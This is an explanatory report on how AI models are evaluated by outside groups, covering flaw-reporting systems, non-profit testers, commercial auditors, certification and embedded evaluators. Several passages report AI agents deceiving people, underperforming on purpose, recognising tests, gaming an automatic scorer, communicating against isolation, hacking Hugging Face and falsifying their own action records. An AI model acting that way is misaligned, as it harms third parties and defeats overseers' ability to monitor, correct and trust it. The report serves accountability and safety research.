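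*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs and protect the people who submit them, and a shared system for passing reports on. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a version of that system after comparing 12 existing reporting channels. Only three of the channels allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same trick might work on several companies' models.

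FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields and gets a standard report that software can read. The reporter can keep the report or send it to any combination of developers, security agencies and incident databases, and FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.

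OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the flaw-reporting system, along with public-interest and security organisations, and several of these partners have committed to connecting their own systems to it. It can also send reports to a company's official email address, so developers can receive them without adopting the system, though no company has to act on them. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether more people report flaws or companies fix them faster.

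### When the company pays

Researchers can avoid many of these obstacles by working with the company. In 2020 a team at Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson audited pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants. Applicants played short computer games, and a model compared their results with those of the employer's successful staff. Pymetrics funded the audit and gave the team its source code, which an adversarial auditor would not have seen. The agreement protected the team's right to publish.

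The auditors mainly examined whether pymetrics correctly applied its own check for discrimination, which was based on the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance. Under this rule, if half of male applicants pass, at least 40 per cent of female applicants should. The auditors looked for mistakes in the code and for ways that staff could get around the check, and concluded that it worked as pymetrics described.

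Critics said the scope was too narrow. The audit didn't establish whether the games predict job performance, and even a tool that rejected applicants at random would easily pass the four-fifths rule. It also didn't settle whether the games are fair to applicants with disabilities. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the paper about the audit, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. None of this makes the finding wrong. The university team could do honest work and publish it, and pymetrics could still get a favourable headline, because both sides had agreed on a test that the product was likely to pass.

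Industry money also reaches academics who aren't auditing anyone. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, of the computer science faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, most had taken money from large technology companies. Companies also give support in kind, and five of the 13 in the 2025 Index disclose that they let outside researchers use their models for free. Access can also depend on connections. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes.

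The Index team disclosed that its host centre at Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the Index's history, and Google scored 41. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the scoring. Google's score is some evidence for that, and anyone who doubts IBM's can read the published report and rescore IBM. It would be much harder to find out whether a department had dropped a project, or never proposed it, because a sponsor might object.

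## What can specialist non-profit evaluators do?

Specialist non-profit evaluators study the dangers of AI models full time, whereas a university lab may do so for one paper and then move on. AI companies let some of these evaluators use unreleased models and read internal documents. The companies mostly give this access voluntarily, so they set many of the terms.

### The main organisations

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, could escape human control. It began as a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It had about 35 staff in September 2026. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments,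 but it accepts free use of their models.

SecureBio works on biological risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model handles practical problems in virology, among the outside tests of GPT-5. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators. Transluce specialises more in tools than in a single danger, and builds software that helps people examine what models and agents do. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their operators.

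AVERI focuses on how auditing should work. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies *Frontier AI Auditing*, with its four assurance levels, as AVERI's founding framework.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and setting up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It now belongs with the commercial firms, but its results are useful here because it has done so much pre-release testing.

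### Testing a model shortly before release

The company gives the tester access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from late in its training. For GPT-5, OpenAI also supplied some of its own test results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. The testers use their own methods and report back to the company, which usually summarises their findings in the system card, a document it publishes with the model.

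Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the contract extracts that OpenAI published, the outputs of an unreleased model count as confidential, and the tester needs written approval to publish anything about them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), GPT-5 testers could publish without approval if they ran their tests on the released model. They still needed OpenAI's permission to write about problems that appeared only in the pre-release version.

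Even short tests can turn up something important. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo Research's findings since 2024. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In September 2025, Apollo had only a few days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but found evidence that the model sometimes underperformed deliberately and could tell when it was being tested.

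A small group can also check a company's experiments without repeating them. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outside groups had the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked assessors, including METR, to review its methods and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations in its final procedure and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

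Non-profit evaluators have often had too little time to test models. METR, for example, had only a short time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. Agents often do better once testers have found the right tools and instructions for them, so a low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

Late changes can also make a test less useful. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

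More time would not solve the problem of models recognising tests. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen. In February 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Apollo's more recent conclusions are often comparative. For example, it found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk from scheming than the models it was compared with. Such comparisons help a company decide whether a release would increase risk, but several small increases could each pass this kind of test and still add up to a substantial one.

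Testing just before launch also comes too late for some risks, as METR argued in January 2025, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But evaluators can't learn what happened during a model's development by testing the finished model.

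### Reviewing a company's own argument

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

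This kind of review takes relatively few people, and it separates whether a conclusion is true from whether the company has shown it to be true, two questions that companies tend to merge in press releases. The reviewer still depends on what the company provides. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions.

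METR staff have also spent several weeks inside Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents, and found weaknesses in both.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried assessing companies as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

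Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, along with incidents that companies had reported privately. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR released the public report in May.

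METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one able to survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

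No outsider could have reached this conclusion by testing public products. The risk assessment also covers a period of time at four companies, so METR can repeat it without waiting for a product launch. METR carried out a second one between August and October 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any others started besides the four known to have finished. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

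METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator would want to know which company was watching its agents least carefully, but the report was not designed to show that. It gave the public a credible warning about the industry but little help in holding any one company to account. METR responds that this was a pilot with no established template, and accepts that future assessments need clearer rules about disclosure. Some of the companies might have refused to take part under stricter terms.

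### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and whether it was complete, the company gave them more data and invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

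The two main sources for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) were a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, which led to the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

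The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This is a problem for an investigation that relied on transcripts, although the investigators could also compare the transcripts with the messages.

METR and Apollo had already tested one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation on 26 June. Apollo's assessment, dated 9 July, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. The agents had set up their main message board the evening before. Both assessments may still be correct, since an unreleased model also took part and a test of one model may not show what hundreds of agents will do together. But the case shows that a reassuring pre-release result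 is weak evidence of what is happening inside the company.

Several things remained unverified:

- **Completeness.** OpenAI collected the data, and the investigators knew that a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity was missing.
- **Analysis.** To read every transcript during their six days at OpenAI, each of the three would have had to finish about 70 very long documents a day. They handed much of the work to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".
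- **Related events.** The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.
- **OpenAI's account.** OpenAI published its own report the same day, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

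METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigators got a large part of the evidence about the attack, but they could not trace where the behaviour came from because the training incidents were out of scope.

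OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It let METR quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from the gaps it noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected how it drafted and edited the report.

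A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. That seems the right comparison for a serious incident, because air-crash investigators don't have to worry about whether the airline will invite them back.

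### Is access or capacity the bottleneck?

The largest AI companies employ thousands of people, many times METR's staff. Few people know enough about frontier models to assess them, and the companies want to hire those people too. Some leave the companies to work for evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Donations help with recruitment, and METR has hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and moved some of its strongest contractors into full-time jobs.

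A new evaluator would also need to win the companies' trust, which takes longer than hiring. That trust depends partly on security, because evaluators hold confidential information. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Computing power is another constraint. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. It could probably have paid for these itself, but many smaller groups could not.

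METR's earlier view was that outside assessment was limited more by companies' reluctance to share access and information than by METR's own capacity or expertise. It admitted that it could not promise thorough tests of every leading company's models at short notice. But a company could let METR review a testing plan or have one METR employee observe the company's work, neither of which would take many people.

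Events in 2026 mostly support this view. METR was still small, but once companies gave it access, it assessed four of them, investigated a major incident and found weaknesses in two monitoring systems. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could answer more questions each time OpenAI gave them more data. Access also continued to limit what evaluators could tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, even after giving it unusually deep access that autumn.

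But evaluators' limited capacity is a growing part of the problem. Three people could not read everything OpenAI gave them, and the next incident may involve more agents. Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

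More staff would help with both of these, but less with a problem Cotra raised a month after the investigation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she argued that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If she is right, even an evaluator with full access and ten times the staff would have to rely heavily on judgement, so it should publish as much of its evidence as it can for others to examine.

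## What do commercial firms bring?

Commercial firms can hire more people as soon as clients pay for more work, while non-profits usually have to raise donations first. Many of the firms are also far larger. The accountancy network KPMG has 276,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026), while METR has about 35. Few of KPMG's staff could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but most commercial assessment has little to do with frontier models. A more typical client is a bank that wants its loan software checked.

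### What the firms sell

Accountancy networks and consultancies mostly examine how a client manages its AI. PwC, for example, sells a service in the UK called Assurance for AI. In a typical engagement of this kind, staff interview the people responsible for a bank's loan software, compare its records with the bank's policies, test a sample of its decisions and report to the board. Many firms also sell advice. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT, sorts the market's products into two main groups, with consulting, training and help with procedures in one and technical tools for assessing AI systems in the other. A firm that has helped a client design its controls has a conflict of interest if it later assesses them.

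BSI, Britain's national standards body, certifies companies' management systems and tests individual AI products. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), BSI tests products by examining a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. BSI follows a technical standard for measuring bias, so that another tester could repeat the work.

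Security testers attack the product. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before its release in August 2025. It gave the model hacking tasks that involved evading detection, attacking simulated networks and finding flaws in software. HackerOne's customers instead pay freelance hackers a bounty for each valid flaw they report.

BABL AI, an American firm, sells bias audits, including the kind that New York City requires for hiring software. The client supplies records of how many applicants of each sex and ethnic group the software passed. The auditor divides each group's pass rate by the highest pass rate of any group. If the software passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The arithmetic is easy, so the quality of the audit depends heavily on whether the client's records are complete.

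Some start-ups specialise in frontier models, including Goodfire and Apollo Research, which is now a for-profit company. Goodfire, which became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026, studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A client might ask it to look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, and to check whether suppressing that activity changes the model's behaviour.

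### Audits that come with insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, combines an audit with insurance. It has written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Suppose a company sells a customer-service agent to shops. Testers check whether the agent leaks personal data or promises refunds that a shop doesn't offer. The company fixes the problems they find, gets a certificate, and can buy insurance against losses from failures of this kind.

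This gives the insurer a reason to want accurate testing, because it pays out if the tests were too lenient. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so under a $50 million limit, a failure that does $5 billion of damage costs it no more than one that does $50 million. Insurance should therefore encourage careful checks for frequent, modest failures, which also give the insurer a history of claims to learn from. It gives the insurer much less reason to look for rare catastrophes.

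Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also recommend requiring frontier AI companies that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which could gain customers from such a rule.

### What firms add besides staff

Large firms are used to handling other companies' confidential information. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. An AI developer that hesitates to show its training records to a small non-profit may already show its accounts to a large accountancy network.

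Audit firms also record each test, the evidence for each conclusion and who reviewed it, so another team can retrace their steps. A small research group with five days of access to a model may skip this tedious work.

Some of the people involved have professional duties. A chartered accountant, for example, must follow a code of ethics that covers objectivity and confidentiality, and the professional body can expel members who break it. But the code may not bind a data scientist on the same project. AI assurance in the UK has no professional body of its own and no agreed list of required skills, according to techUK, a trade association for technology companies. ICAEW (2025), the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, noted that firms were already selling third-party AI assurance while people still disagreed about what good work looks like.

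A client can also sue a firm for negligent work, and a large firm has the money and insurance to pay. That should make the firm more careful, but its contract usually caps what the client can recover. Liability protects the public less than it protects the client, because people harmed by the AI system have no contract with the firm, which makes it much harder for them to sue.

### The size of the UK market

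The latest official UK figures, from November 2024, come from an economic analysis that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Frontier estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Together they employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 others and held focus groups, mainly to learn what people knew and wanted.

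Much of this billion pounds has nothing to do with third-party assessment:

| Type of supplier | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and have built assurance in-house | 33 |

The specialised companies generated about £360 million, and most of them were small. The total leaves out universities and non-profits because they don't sell commercial services. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

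Forecasts of the UK AI assurance market's size in 2035 vary widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion if growth continues at roughly the rate of the previous five years. Less than a year later, the government's roadmap projected more than £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The first projection implies annual growth of 18 to 19 per cent from £1.01 billion in 2024, and the second about 30 per cent. In mid-2026 techUK was still quoting the 2024 estimate, so there has been little new data to test these projections against.

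The survey also suggests that UK businesses think of assurance mainly as compliance audits, which 94 per cent of respondents were familiar with. Only 35 per cent had heard of red teaming. Most buyers want assurance to protect their reputation, according to the economic analysis, and a certificate meets that need well.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its work. A company that makes hiring software would go through these steps:

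1. The company chooses the scope, meaning the products, offices and activities that the certificate will cover.
2. It assesses the risks of its AI, including the effects on job applicants, and decides which risks it will accept. The standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The company writes down which ones it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.
3. It puts the system into practice and audits itself, and senior managers review the results.
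4. An outside certification body reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for a full audit.
5. Auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They might pick three product updates and ask for the risk assessment of each.
6. The company corrects any serious failings. Someone at the certification body who was not on the audit team then decides whether to issue the certificate.
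7. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter check, and the company needs a new full audit to renew it.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifier. It came out in July 2025 and builds on older rules for all management-system certifiers, which forbid them to act as consultants on a system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the certifier must allow enough time for the audit and that the audit team must understand AI technology and its risks. Otherwise, a certifier could send someone who can inspect a quality manual but doesn't know how to question a risk assessment of a language model. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, can check whether a certifier meets the requirements.

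None of these steps requires the auditor to test what a model can do. Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the American certifier Schellman in January 2025. Four months later, Apollo Research reported strategic deception by an early version of Claude Opus 4. The two findings are compatible because Schellman assessed Anthropic's procedures rather than its models.

The company also decides how much risk it will accept, so two certified companies could follow their procedures exactly and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same dangerous model. A certificate lasts for three years, and by the time it expires the company will have retired many of the models it had when the auditors visited.

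A certificate is still useful to a business choosing a supplier, because it is evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and that staff keep records and follow up problems. But a badge on a chatbot's website could easily mislead members of the public into thinking that someone had found the chatbot safe. In DSIT's focus groups, people judging whether an AI system was trustworthy looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a quality mark.

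### Accenture's work at Anthropic

In September 2026 Accenture, a large consultancy, took on the assessment of Anthropic's frontier models. It will test and red-team them, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought, leads the work. The deal valued Faculty at about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*.

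Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Separately, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the announcement (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026), so investors seem to have expected the deal to be good for its business.

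The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to its programming tool Claude Code for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture also charges other companies for help installing Claude, and sells a cybersecurity product that it launched with Anthropic.

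Accenture is Anthropic's customer, sales partner and evaluator, so its work is partly a second-party audit. It has good reasons to want to know about Claude's faults, because it relies on the model and recommends it to clients, but less reason to want the public to know about them.

A month after the deal, Anthropic published its criteria for independent evaluators. Under these criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial criterion, since even a fee of $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because it has built a dedicated business around Claude and given Claude to tens of thousands of programmers. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the managers who run that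 business would probably object to a damning report.

Anthropic couldn't have avoided this problem by choosing another big firm. KPMG announced in May 2026 that it would build Claude into the platform its staff use to advise clients and prepare their taxes, and PwC announced a Claude deal the same week.

### Testing more than performance

Some of the criticism of current testing comes from commercial firms. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that evaluations "all lean into that performance-only view of the world". He said many of them don't measure how often a model introduces security flaws into software, or how much its answers vary when people word requests differently.

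Suppose two models each complete 90 of 100 programming tasks, but one leaves a security hole in two of its 90 programs and the other in 20. They get the same score on a test that checks only whether the programs work, though a bank should not treat them as equals. Syphard makes a similar point about variation, since an average can hide that a model does well with one wording and badly with another.

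Curi links the problem to marketing, since parts of today's testing began as a way to advertise new models' skills in coding and mathematics. Syphard is right that a buyer learns little about how safe code is from a high score on a coding test, but his "all" is too strong. Apollo, for example, tests for deception, and METR looks at how agents behave when a task is too hard. Booz Allen also sells evaluations, so it benefits if clients think the usual tests are inadequate.

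### Can the market supply good assessors?

The best argument for commercial assessors is that their supply can grow with demand. DSIT counted 84 specialised AI assurance companies in the UK in 2024, up from 17 in a government study published in 2023, although the two studies may have counted somewhat differently. Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety groups as too close to the leading AI companies, which makes outside businesses attractive to them. But businesses can have such ties too, as Accenture's case shows.

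Liability is the other part of the argument. A firm that approves a bad system risks a lawsuit and the loss of other clients. This threat works best when the failure is visible and someone can trace it to the audit. If hiring software rejects qualified women for years, a court can examine the bias audit, but it will be much harder to prove that a better auditor would have prevented an attack that a model helped someone plan.

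Commercial firms can add staff more easily than expertise. UK firms told the government that they struggle to find people with all the skills they need, which can include machine learning, law and technical standards. Even Accenture has put a company it bought in charge of its work at Anthropic. The government's roadmap also reports that some paying clients withhold information from assessors because they worry about trade secrets or security, or because they want to release the product quickly.

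Competition can also lower standards. A client that mainly wants to protect its reputation may hire whichever auditor seems likely to ask the fewest questions, and an auditor that depends on fees will find it harder to turn the work down. Frontier Economics lists information asymmetries among the barriers holding back the UK market. When buyers can't tell careful audits from careless ones, a careful firm has trouble justifying its higher price. The government admitted in 2025 that the quality of what the market supplied was unclear. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

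Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and subcontracting or a consortium where one firm lacks the necessary skills. An accountancy network could check whether a developer followed its own release rules while a specialist evaluator tests the model. Each would be doing what it does well, but one of them would need to take responsibility for the overall conclusion. Otherwise, each could report on its own part without either having to judge whether the company should have released the model.

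## What changes when assessors work inside the company?

Several assessors, including Accenture, have staff inside a frontier AI company or soon will. Until autumn 2026, outside testers mostly saw a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, or came in to investigate a single incident. An embedded evaluator stays longer and can see how the company trains, tests and uses its models. But the evaluator works on the company's premises and under its rules, and the company can remove some of the evaluator's findings from the published report.

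### The September 2026 pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to give a team from an outside organisation such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cites posts by Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

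Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and he called embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments to slow down verifiable. Two companies might agree to finish certain safety work before starting their next big training runs. But neither could see what the other was training, so each would have a reason to suspect the other of cheating and to cheat first. An evaluator inside each company could tell the other company whether its host was keeping the agreement.

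The other reason is that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier. For example, a model in use inside the company might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Training records can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. Suppose a model learns during training that it scores higher by fooling the automatic grader than by doing the task. By the end, it may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. An outsider who gets the finished model for a week would then see good behaviour, but an evaluator with the training transcripts could look for where the cheating began.

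Soon after the pledges, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they could still achieve little for three reasons: evaluators might lack the access they need, have too few resources, or produce findings that carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For example, an evaluator can check the claim "our models have not tried to disable monitoring during internal use", but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

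### What the contracts allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

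The tables below compare the terms, using the announcements, press reports, and the long extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash means these sources don't give the term, though the contract may cover it.

| Assessor | Duration | Staff | Access | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Six | "Employee-like", with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | About 15 interviews for its study of research speed |
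| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; past transcripts | — |
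| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

| Assessor | Payment | Redaction right | Limits on publication | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, but free use of models | Certain sensitive information; in the study of research speed, anything non-public | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can disclose that it made redactions | — |
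| Apollo Research at OpenAI | — | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| METR at OpenAI | None, under METR's usual policy | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No results about internal-only models | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |
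| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR staff with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to separate projects, each with its own question and list of materials.

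The projects also differ. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in one very large reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It sets its own priorities within that run, so it can follow up on anything unexpected. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent information.

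### Restrictions on what evaluators can publish

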